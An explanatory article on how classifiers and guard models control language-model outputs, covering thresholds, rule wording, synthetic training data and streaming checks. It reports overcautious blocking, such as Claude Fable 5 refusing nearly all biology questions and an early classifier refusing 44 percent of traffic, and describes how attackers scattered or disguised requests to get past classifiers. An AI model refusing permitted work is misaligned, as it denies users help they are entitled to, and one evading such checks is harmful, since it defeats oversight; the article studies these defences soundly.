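# Using algorithms to control language models: filters, guard models and the problem of checking that they generalise

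## What a control layer is and why language models are given one

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use these models to build chatbots and, increasingly, agents, which carry out tasks on a computer without a person guiding each step. A model that has learned from much of the public internet can produce a lot that its operator does not want, from hate speech to instructions for making a weapon, so operators surround it with other algorithms. Some of these score each message before the model receives it, or each answer before the user does. Others are ordinary program code that forbids particular actions. Together they form a control layer, and the model inside it is the guarded model. Control layers are now common in chat products, but nobody has a settled method for showing that one will work in situations its builders did not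 foresee.

### How a model writes, and what training it to refuse changes

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the text so far to compute a number for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these numbers into probabilities. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) call the models "complex probability-calculating machines" and point out that they have no built-in way to verify whether an output is useful, correct or harmful.

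The conversion usually runs through a function called softmax. If z_i is the number for token i, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so every token keeps some probability, however small. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and it never reaches exactly zero either.

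Training changes the numbers that go into this formula. Developers can remove material from the text a model learns from, train it further on selected examples, or use human ratings to reward some kinds of answer over others. After such training, the model is very likely to refuse a dangerous request, but it will still answer if people ask often enough. Suppose a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000. Someone who sends it 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent.

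Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, so some continuations never appear for a given prompt. This gives only limited protection, because the probabilities depend on the prompt, which the user writes. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In terms of the formula, it is a context in which refusal is no longer the likely continuation.

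Training can make a model much more likely to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. Because the tests consist of jailbreak attempts, this figure does not carry over to ordinary traffic, but it is relevant to people who intend harm, since their requests are not ordinary traffic.

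### One request, from prompt to response

The control layer is all the algorithms outside the guarded model's own training that check, block or redirect what the model does. Many authors call part of it a "guardrail". *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as the input or output of a language model, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk.

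A shop that sells running gear might have a chatbot on its website that is allowed to discuss sizes, delivery and returns but must not give medical advice. A customer might write that her knee swells after long runs and ask how much ibuprofen to take before a race.

Her message goes first to the prompt check, which in this shop is a classifier, an algorithm that gives a text a score for belonging to a class. The class here is "asks for medical advice", and the message scores 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any score above the shop's threshold of 0.7 counts as a flag, so the software sends back a fixed sentence that recommends a pharmacist, and the guarded model never receives the question. An operator can instead show a warning, have a second model rewrite the prompt, or use a fallback, which means sending the flagged request to a less capable model.

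Another customer asks which knee brace to buy. This message scores 0.2, passes, and reaches the guarded model, which generates an answer. The answer may still break the rule, for example if it recommends a brace and then explains how to treat a torn ligament. An answer check therefore scores the text before the customer can read it, and only an answer that passes becomes the response. If the guarded model can also act, by placing orders or sending emails, the layer may include checks on its actions. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that stops an agent from spending more than a set sum.

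To test the classifier, the shop's staff read 1,000 old exchanges and find 50 that involve medical advice. With the threshold at 0.7, the classifier flags 45 of the 50 and misses five, so its recall, the share of forbidden exchanges that it flags, is 90 percent. It also flags 19 of the 950 harmless exchanges, and these are false positives. When the staff raise the threshold to 0.9, the classifier flags only four harmless exchanges, but it catches only 35 of the 50 forbidden ones, and recall drops to 70 percent. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. No threshold can eliminate both unless every forbidden exchange scores higher than every harmless one, which seldom happens with real text.

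A classifier of this kind is itself a statistical model, so adding one changes the odds again but can't rule out any output. Rules in ordinary code can. If the chatbot's software has no function for refunds above 100 dollars, a user can't get one however they word the request. How much the classifier adds depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the guarded model. If the model lets through 8.5 percent of jailbreak attempts and the classifier misses 10 percent of attempts, 0.85 percent get past both, provided the two fail independently. If a disguise that gets past the model usually gets past the classifier too, the figure could be close to 8.5 percent. People who design jailbreaks have every reason to look for prompts that get past both.

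### From comment moderation to frontier models

Social media platforms and websites with comment sections needed filters for harmful text before chatbots existed, and Ji and colleagues note that many of the tools developers now put around language models come from there. The best known is probably Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. According to François and colleagues, its first versions rated comments as more toxic when they contained words like "Muslim" or "gay". These words appeared often in abusive comments in the training data, so the classifier learned to associate them with toxicity.

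*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation model that OpenAI built for its own service. It gives two motives for filtering. The provider wants assurance that its models will not produce content its policies disallow, and business customers, such as makers of educational software, want control of their own. The moderation model covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Public datasets were a poor basis for it because they consisted mostly of short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while OpenAI's users sent much longer prompts that often included worked examples for the language model to imitate. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers train or test a classifier and the cases it meets in use. The team therefore repeatedly selected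 real traffic for people to label, mainly texts that the current classifier scored high or was unsure about. For rare categories, this selection found up to 22 times as many harmful samples.

Two tools from 2023 made filtering available to developers outside the large laboratories. One was *NeMo Guardrails*, a toolkit that sits between the user and any language model, which Nvidia researchers presented in October (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023). They distinguish rails embedded in a model by training, which users cannot easily change, from programmable rails that a developer adds while the system runs. They tested the checks with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. The model alone blocked 93 percent of the harmful prompts. Adding a check on the prompt and another on the answer raised this to nearly 99 percent, but also blocked 2 percent of the helpful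 prompts. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy because the researchers had picked the harmful prompts with the highest harm scores in an existing collection, which left few borderline cases.

Meta followed in December with a guard model, a language model that serves as a safety classifier for another model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama Guard* why they did not reuse existing tools for moderating online content. Those tools did not distinguish a user's requests from an AI system's answers, which pose different risks. Each tool enforced one fixed policy. Developers could use the tools only through the vendor's interface and could not retrain them, and the underlying models were small. Llama Guard takes a policy written in plain language as part of its input, so a developer can change the categories it checks for by editing the text.

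In February 2024, Dong and colleagues reviewed three open-source tools: Llama Guard, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI. They concluded that all three supplied basic infrastructure without thorough study of whether developers could build a satisfactory guardrail from it. They wanted developers to treat guardrails like safety-critical software, with a documented process from specification through design to verification, and cited the industrial standards ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178 for aircraft.

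The practice spread faster than the engineering discipline they had asked for. A year later, François and colleagues called safety classifiers "a widespread practice in most chat applications", but listed the lack of guidance and standard evaluation among the obstacles developers still faced. In 2026, the most capable models come with several such controls at once. OpenAI combines trained refusals with system-wide classifiers and later checks of stored conversations. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic trains from a written list of rules, an approach known as Constitutional Classifiers. When one of them flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to the less capable Opus 5.

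### The case for outside controls, and the case against relying on them

The strongest practical reason for keeping controls outside the model is that developers can change them quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon and did not yet have a more precise classifier. It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, and in August 2026 reported that the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. The guarded model did not have to change. Developers can also tighten controls quickly. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the model had returned with a new classifier said to block the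 technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure is evidence of a fast repair, but it covers only one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is little guide to how well the classifier would block a new jailbreak.

Separate controls also let developers treat different dangers and users differently. A classifier for biology can have a lower threshold than one for profanity, and a team can count either classifier's errors on labelled texts without running the guarded model. A company can also offer the same model with more or less protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents the two as configurations of a single model, with additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for Fable, the version for general use.

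However, a control layer adds computation and delay. The full NeMo Guardrails procedure, which steers a conversation by calling the language model three times in sequence, took about three times as long as an ordinary call and cost about three times as much. Smaller classifiers need far less computation, but they still add delay and memory use, and somebody has to maintain them. François and colleagues point out that when the traffic changes, both the guarded model and its classifiers may need retraining.

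The people a control layer hinders most are often users who did nothing wrong. Harmful requests are rare, so even a classifier with a low false positive rate can flag many more harmless prompts than harmful ones. In the traffic that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04 percent of prompts involved self-harm, or 400 in a million. A classifier that caught all 400 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless prompts would flag nearly 10,000 of them, about 25 for every true case. In specialised fields, the restrictions most affect the people who have most use for the model. After the August update, Fable 5 still handed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet use the model for research or drug development. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems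 and some long-running tasks with no direct connection to security.

The control layer is separate software, usually running on the company's own servers. When a developer publishes the model itself for download, anyone can run it without the filters, however accurate the filters are. Operators can add a tool like Llama Guard, which is also free to download, but nothing requires them to. Safeguards trained into the model are not a reliable substitute, since Ji and colleagues cite research suggesting that users who train the model further can weaken them without intending to.

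Outside controls can still be worthwhile for a company that hosts its own model, but the points above are reasons not to rely on them alone. The people who build these tools tend to agree. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers not to use their toolkit as a stand-alone solution where safety is at stake, and to combine it with trained refusals whenever they can.

### Three questions for research

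Developers can find it hard to state the rule they want enforced. "No medical advice", for example, doesn't settle whether the model may answer a customer who asks if a compression sleeve helps with shin splints, a question that sales assistants answer every day. The difficulty is more serious in biology, because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the same request can come from a vaccine researcher or from someone with worse intentions. Dong and colleagues add that requirements vary between countries and organisations and can conflict. A classifier trained on an unclear rule will reproduce its ambiguity, and nobody will be able to say which of the classifier's decisions are errors.

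Whether the control layer can enforce the rule acceptably depends on its misses, false positives, delay and expense taken together, and on who bears them. A miss in the running shop leads to some bad advice about a knee. Anthropic accepted a very large number of false positives in biology because it thought a single miss could be catastrophic. A classifier with the same error rates in both settings might suit one and be useless in the other.

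The hardest of the three questions is whether anyone can show that the control holds on new cases. The shop cannot learn from its 1,000 exchanges what customers will ask once it starts selling food supplements. Professional tests have much the same limitation. Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 prompts and responses and divided them at random, three quarters for training and one quarter for evaluation, so their main test set resembled the training data. They also tried the model on two public benchmarks with different categories, which is better evidence but still covers only cases that someone had already collected. In 2024, Dong and colleagues named generalisation to unforeseen scenarios as an open problem. Mathematics helps only partly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that some policies can be enforced exactly and that no general promise of a perfect guardrail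 can be kept, but a developer cannot use the result to work out how often a particular filter will fail.

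## Writing the rule and turning it into training data

The aim "no help with chemical weapons" is too vague to apply to individual messages. It doesn't settle whether to answer a history student who asks why armies used gas in the First World War, or a swimming pool manager who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Before training a classifier, somebody has to decide which requests the rule covers, write that decision down and produce thousands of labelled examples that follow it. A mistake at any of these stages ends up in the classifier, and testing may not expose it because the people who label the test data usually work from the same rule.

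### How the wording changes the labels

The running shop's ban on medical advice has the same difficulty on a small scale. Its staff could write the rule in at least two ways. Wording A flags any request about preventing, diagnosing or treating an injury or illness. Wording B flags any request to assess the customer's own body or to say how much of a substance is safe to take.

| Customer's request | Wording A | Wording B |
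|---|---|---|
| Is the pain in my heel a stress fracture? | flag | flag |
| Does a compression sleeve help with shin splints? | flag | allow |
| Which of your socks prevent blisters? | flag | allow |
| How many caffeine gels can I safely take in one race? | allow | flag |
| Can I return shoes that don't fit? | allow | allow |

Both wordings are defensible. Wording A keeps the chatbot away from anything a physiotherapist would handle, but it also stops the chatbot from helping to sell socks. Wording B permits ordinary sales talk and catches the caffeine question, which could matter to a customer with a heart condition. The wordings agree on only two of the five requests, so if the staff trained a classifier under wording A and an outsider tested it under wording B, the classifier would seem to get three wrong even if it had learned wording A perfectly.

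People also disagree when they work from the same wording. Suppose two employees label the same 200 messages under wording A. Each flags 18, but only 12 messages are on both lists. They agree on 188 of the 200, or 94 percent, which sounds high because most of the messages are about sizes and deliveries. A common correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each had flagged 18 messages at random. For the shop, p_e is 0.09² + 0.91², or about 0.84, and kappa is 0.63. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

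This disagreement limits what any test of the classifier can show. A classifier that copied the first employee's decisions exactly would have a recall of 12 out of 18, or 67 percent, against the second employee's labels. A reader who sees only the 67 percent can't tell whether the classifier is poor or the rule is vague. A majority vote among several labellers gives each message a single label, but it doesn't settle which reading of the rule the shop wants. Sending the disputed messages back to whoever wrote the rule is more useful, because that person can add a line such as "recommending products the shop sells is allowed".

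### Lists, constitutions and policies supplied at use

The simplest written form of a rule is a fixed list of harm categories. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, maintains a list with headings such as "indiscriminate weapons" and "specialized advice", and later versions of Meta's Llama Guard use its categories. A shared list lets developers compare classifiers category by category. But "specialized advice" could cover both the compression sleeve and the dose of a heart medicine, so somebody still has to write a definition under each heading. The shop's two wordings would be two such definitions. A general list also omits many things that a particular business cares about.

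A constitution lists what is forbidden in more detail, and also lists what is allowed. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) published the one they used for chemical weapons. Its forbidden part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, as well as evading the controls on those chemicals. Using the treaty's schedule was sensible because labellers might otherwise argue about which chemicals count.

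The allowed part is much longer. It includes the chemistry of cooking, soap and fireworks, school laboratory work, and very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. These crimes count as "harmless" only because this classifier should leave them to other controls.

Developers sometimes deliberately make a rule broader than their aim. Sharma and colleagues also trained their prompt classifier to flag attempts to set up coded communication with the model, even when the coded content is harmless. A child who teaches a chatbot a secret alphabet for a treasure hunt would break this rule. The researchers accepted this because a classifier can't tell whether text is harmful without deciphering it.

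The third form is a policy text that the guard model receives together with the message, so developers can change the rule without retraining the model. Llama Guard already allowed this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) presented two downloadable models of this kind, which reason in writing before they give a verdict. OpenAI's examples include a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. The documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how Mozilla.ai's software library passes the policy to the model as the system message, the standing instruction that a model reads before anything else. The model's reply ends in either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

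Several research groups have since developed the idea. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a policy is an ordered list of rules, each with a label that has no meaning outside that policy, so the same label can stand for fake reviews at one company and medical advice at another. *RePolicy* (2026) deals with organisations that have many policies. Its guard model reads a short description of each policy's scope, selects the policy that seems to apply, then reads that policy in full and judges by it. The model has less to read this way, but it can now choose the wrong policy as well as misapply the right one, so the researchers measure the two steps separately. Reasoning about a long policy also takes time. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a guard model to compress its reasoning into ten internal steps that it does not write out. It ran about 11 times as fast as a comparable model that reasons in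 text.

This flexibility can reduce accuracy. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which models judged each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every judgement matched the reference labels. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3 percent of the texts, compared with 32.5 percent for the general model OpenAI built it from and 52.2 percent for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool.

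These figures understate the model's accuracy on each policy, because one wrong judgement makes the whole text count as wrong. With ten policies per text and independent errors, 46.3 percent would correspond to about 93 percent accuracy on each policy. With five policies, it would be about 86 percent. OpenAI does not say how many policies each text had, so outsiders cannot work out how often the model misapplies a single rule. The model's written reasoning helps a developer find out why a verdict went wrong, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

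### From a constitution to a training set

Sharma and colleagues had a language model write the examples instead of collecting real requests for chemical weapons, which are rare and unpleasant to handle. The shop could do the same for its own rule.

The first step is to list the forbidden and allowed classes. For the shop, the forbidden classes might include "asks for a diagnosis" and "asks for a safe dose", and the allowed classes might include "asks which product suits a type of run" and "asks about returns".

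A language model then writes requests that cover all the classes, along with both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, trained to assist but not to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write many of the harmful examples. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so a second model removes the refusals.

The next step is to multiply the examples. Software paraphrases them, translates them into other languages, changes the instructions around them and wraps them in known styles of jailbreak, sometimes several at once. Every altered copy keeps the original's label, which is correct only if the meaning is unchanged. A clumsy translation can turn a question about a dose into one about a price. For their test prompts, the researchers checked this by comparing the answer to each altered prompt with the answer to the original, and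 discarded the prompt if the two answers had too little in common.

The labels largely follow from the first step. A text is labelled harmful if the model wrote it for a forbidden class and harmless if the model wrote it for an allowed one. Nobody has to read every example, which is the main saving over labelling by hand. Developers can also produce a new training set quickly when the rule changes.

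Generated examples don't cover everything customers write, so the researchers added a large pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers. They got these from outside contractors and did not use customers' conversations.

Training then adjusts the classifier so that its scores come close to the labels. In simplified form it minimises

L = −(1/n) Σ_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ]

where n is the number of examples, y_i is 1 if example i has the label "harmful" and 0 if not, and p_i is the probability of harm that the classifier gives it. A confident wrong answer makes L large. The classifier that checks answers has to give a score before the answer is complete, so it also trains on beginnings of answers. Each beginning gets the label of the whole answer. A polite first sentence therefore counts as harmful if something forbidden comes later, and the classifier has to learn how much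 an opening reveals about what follows.

Sharma and colleagues found that adding harmless examples generated from the allowed list improved a classifier's robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40 percent, compared with using only the pool of ordinary requests as harmless examples. They suggest this is because developers set the classifier's threshold to keep false positives below a limit. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless questions about soap, its threshold has to be high too, and more harmful requests then score below it.

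Some entries on the allowed list, such as "purification of natural gas", "ordering a product on Amazon" and "developing release systems for a computer program", repeat a word or phrase from the forbidden classes in a harmless context. They are probably meant to stop the classifier from treating words such as "purification" as a sign of danger, the kind of mistake that early toxicity filters made with the word "gay".

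An early version of the system refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. The later chemical-weapons version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The researchers credit a much longer allowed list, new thresholds and more varied training data, but they changed all of these at once, along with the constitution, so the improvement can't be attributed to better rules alone.

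### Errors that come from the models involved

When a model writes training data, its faults end up in the data. If it refuses a request and the filter misses the refusal, the training set may contain that refusal with the label "harmful answer". Sharma and colleagues say that removing refusals and off-topic answers was crucial. The model also can't write a realistic example of a danger it has never come across, and if a similar model writes the test questions, the test will have the same gap.

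Examples close to the boundary are the most informative and also the hardest to label. The researchers tried to produce some automatically by having a model invent new attacks, along with harmless requests on similar subjects. They left this material out of the chemical-weapons classifier's training data because the supposedly harmless requests were too similar to the forbidden classes, which made the labels unreliable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* still lists targeted examples near the boundary as a direction for future work. They would probably help, but people who know the subject would have to decide which side of the boundary each one belongs on.

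The classifier also starts out as a language model with tendencies from its earlier training. Sharma and colleagues compared three starting points: a model trained only to continue text, one also trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, and one also trained for helpfulness alone. The first made the best classifier. They suggest that safety training had already given the second model a different idea of harm. It might treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, for example, when the constitution covered only chemical weapons. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the drop in performance, not its cause.

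The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05 percent of those in GPQA, a much harder, graduate-level one. The researchers attributed this to the classifiers' limited grasp of advanced chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. Another possible explanation is that the training data may have had too few harmless examples of advanced chemistry. The constitution's list of allowed topics is full of household products, food and school chemistry, and has far less that resembles a graduate exam. A classifier that has seen advanced chemistry mostly in forbidden examples could learn to associate difficulty with danger. The first explanation calls for a larger classifier and the second for a longer list, but the published experiments don't distinguish between the two.

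### The biology rule for Claude Fable 5

The best-documented recent case of a company rewriting such a rule is Anthropic's revision of its biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which at first blocked almost every biology question. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

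For the August 2026 update, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and generated new training data from the revised text. The update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help them study biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses get more help with clinical work.

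The rule still restricts virology, toxicology and molecular design as whole subjects, much like the shop's wording A, which flags a topic whatever the customer wants to do with it. Anthropic restricts them this way because, as with live vaccines, the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. When two requests are identical, information about who is asking can separate them where better wording can't, and Anthropic has moved towards using it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable kept strong biology safeguards in November, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

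Anthropic reported that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, meaning those with both beneficial and harmful uses, but it published no figures for how often the classifier fails to trigger or for any increase in misses over the old one. The 85 percent reduction in fallbacks doesn't measure either. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks in a week, 20 of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 150. The reduction is 85 percent whether the new classifier catches all 20 harmful requests or only 10. The table of contents of the September system card for Fable 5.1 lists tests of how well the cybersecurity safeguards cover harmful requests, but no section of that name for biology.

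The company has also described the 85 percent figure in two ways. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says the safeguards fire 85 percent less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements can be true if nearly all the original fallbacks came from elementary questions, which is likely given how broad the first classifier was. The September version is more informative because it covers only mistakes. It is good evidence that the rewrite made the model more useful to ordinary people. Anthropic may well have kept misses low too, but outsiders have no number to check this against.

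### What the classifier learns from the examples

The constitution affects the result of training only through the texts that the model wrote and the labels attached to them. If two rules give the same label to every text in the training set, training can't distinguish between them. For example, if the shop's staff had trained their classifier only on questions about stress fractures and returned shoes, wordings A and B would have produced the same data. The classifier's label for the question about socks would then depend on the tendencies of the model it started from and on accidental features of the examples, and rereading the rule would not help anyone predict it.

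OpenAI makes the same point about traditional classifiers, which never receive the policy and have to infer it from similarities among the labelled texts. Anthropic's prompt classifier is a partial exception. It receives each message inside a short task description, which includes an instruction to look for information useful for causing widespread chemical harm. The classifier therefore receives a summary of the rule, but it learns the detailed constitution only from examples.

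This kind of learning can extend somewhat beyond the training data. Sharma and colleagues tested their system on jailbreak attempts that used disguises absent from training, and it refused more than 95 percent of them. All the attempts targeted ten questions about chemical weapons that the researchers had fixed in advance. The result is therefore good evidence that the system can recognise familiar requests in new disguises, but weaker evidence that it can recognise kinds of request that nobody thought to include in the constitution.

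Giving the guard model the policy itself helps to some extent, but the model must first learn from examples how to use it. *SingGuard* (2026) found that placing a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will judge by it. A model trained on the usual harm categories may keep applying them whatever the prompt contains. To address this, the paper trained the model on the same content under different policies, with the correct label determined separately for each, and varied the order and titles of the rules so that the model could not rely on either. The shop's table would serve as training data of this kind, since three of its five requests change label with the rule's wording.

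In *DynaGuard* (2025), training a small language model on ordinary safety data taught it very little about following new rules. The paper reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only when a classifier both catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Training raised the model's score from 41.0 to 79.6 on WildGuard, a conventional safety test, but only from 26.7 to 33.3 on DynaBench, which tests rules that users might write for themselves.

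Training on varied policies improves results, but they remain uneven. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* judged 89.30 percent of cases correctly on one test of user-defined policies and 71.82 percent on DynaBench. A developer can't tell from these averages how accurate such a model will be on a new policy. A practical check is to label a few hundred messages under that policy, including some on which colleagues disagree, and count the model's errors before relying on it.

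## Guard models that read the conversation

A control layer compares a single score with a threshold, but a guard model, like any language model, computes a probability for every possible next token. The usual way to get a single score is to prompt the guard model for a one-word verdict and compare the probabilities of the two permitted words.

### From token probabilities to a score

The software first assembles a prompt for the guard model. For the models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a family from Alibaba, this prompt contains a description of the task, the policy with its harm categories, the conversation and the format for the reply. The verdict comes next, and the software reads off the probabilities of the two label words at that point. The score is

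s = p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

Suppose the running shop's guard model reads the question about ibuprofen and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to all other tokens. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80, which is above the shop's threshold of 0.7. Without the division, the software would compare 0.60 with the threshold and let the message through, although the model gives "unsafe" four times the probability of "safe".

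If z is the number that the model computes for each token before the softmax, the same score is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe)))

so only the difference between the two numbers matters. A difference of 1.39 gives 0.80, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this calculation to compare nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The label words vary between models. IBM's example code for its Granite Guardian models sets "yes" as the risky token and "no" as the safe one, because the model answers whether a text meets a stated criterion, such as violence. Many applications ignore the score and take the word the model writes. If the software always picks the likelier of the two words, this is the same as using a fixed threshold of 0.5.

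Two labels, safe and unsafe, can be too few when organisations disagree about what is harmful. Qwen3Guard adds a third, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. To find such content, the Qwen Team trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair was stricter, and applied the new label where the two disagreed. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

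The choice of mode greatly affects the scores. On Aegis, a benchmark with a strict policy, the version with 8 billion parameters has an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation data, which follow a more permissive policy, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The report's average for English prompts, 90.0, uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. If either mode is used throughout, the average is about 86, close to the 85.8 of WildGuard, a 2024 guard model with only one mode. The 90.0 therefore overstates Qwen3Guard's lead, though the third label is still useful to an operator who knows which mode suits their policy.

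### The prompt, the answer or the whole exchange

A check on the prompt alone can stop a request before the guarded model starts to answer, but it has to predict whether the answer will be harmful, and people disagree about how cautious it should be. The Qwen Team found that benchmarks conflict more over prompts than over answers. The team suggests that some benchmark designers let borderline prompts through and rely on the model to answer safely, while others want to block any risky prompt.

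An answer may not make sense without the question. "Two before the start and one at halfway is fine" is harmless if the customer asked about cups of water, but it is medical advice if she asked about ibuprofen tablets. Most guard models that check answers therefore also receive the prompt.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in this design. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request among harmless material, so the prompt classifier did not recognise it but the guarded model could still piece it together. Others got the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Such disguises also made the guarded model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level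 science test, from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent. The researchers were still concerned, because the gap between those two figures suggested that attackers could find disguises that weakened the model less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the guarded model writes, it scores the answer so far after each batch of tokens. A flag at any point blocks the rest of the answer. The server stores the classifier's computations for text it has already processed, so each new batch adds little work. The researchers did not need a new training method, because their existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

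The older pair used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model, to classify prompts and an even smaller model to classify answers. The exchange classifier used the Haiku-sized model for answers too, so it cost about 50 percent more to run. With the new system, testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, and refusals in the first week of real use fell from 0.073 to 0.038 percent of traffic. The two systems did not necessarily face the same traffic, which weakens the comparison of refusals.

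Reading both the prompt and the answer can also cause errors, because a harmful prompt can lead a guard model to flag a harmless answer. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 harmless answers with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one. With the harmful prompts, the share of answers flagged was 42 percentage points higher for Qwen3Guard and 21 points higher for Llama Guard 3. Wrongly flagging a refusal does little damage in a chat, because the user gets no help either way. It matters more when researchers use a guard model to count successful jailbreaks, because some refusals will then count as successes.

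ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, two guard models that use separate instructions for prompts and answers, showed almost no increase. But a low figure on this test is not always a good sign, because a classifier that ignored the prompt would get a perfect result and still miss the disguised answers that the exchange classifier is meant to catch.

### Judging an unfinished answer

Most chatbots show their answers as they write them. A guard model that waits for the complete text must either delay the whole answer or let the user start reading a harmful one. The Qwen Team therefore released a second version of its guard models, Stream, with an added output layer that classifies the text at every token.

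To train this version, the team needed to know where each harmful answer turns harmful. It cut the answers off after each token and had several language models continue them. It then labelled each answer harmful from the first token at which at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large language model judged the text so far to be unsafe already. The second condition was needed because language models can continue even an innocent opening in a harmful way.

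Stream flags an answer only when two tokens in a row get a bad verdict, so a single stray token can't stop the answer. Its F1 scores average about two points lower than those of the version that reads complete answers. Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and Stream's first flag fell in the same sentence about 86 percent of the time. It did less well on 569 samples that included the guarded model's reasoning, which tends to be long and informal. It detected the harmful content within 128 tokens in about 67 percent of these samples.

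The Qwen Team also compared Stream's running time with that of an ordinary guard model that rereads the whole answer after every 32 tokens. For a 960-token answer, the ordinary model would make 30 passes and process 14,880 tokens of answer text, while Stream would process 960. Storing and reusing computations, as Anthropic does, should remove much of this difference, so the comparison mainly shows how much work an ordinary guard model repeats without doing so.

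### An immediate verdict or reasoning first

Some newer guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, write out an analysis before they give a verdict. They are still a minority. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, evaluates 18 guard models, and only three of them explain their verdicts.

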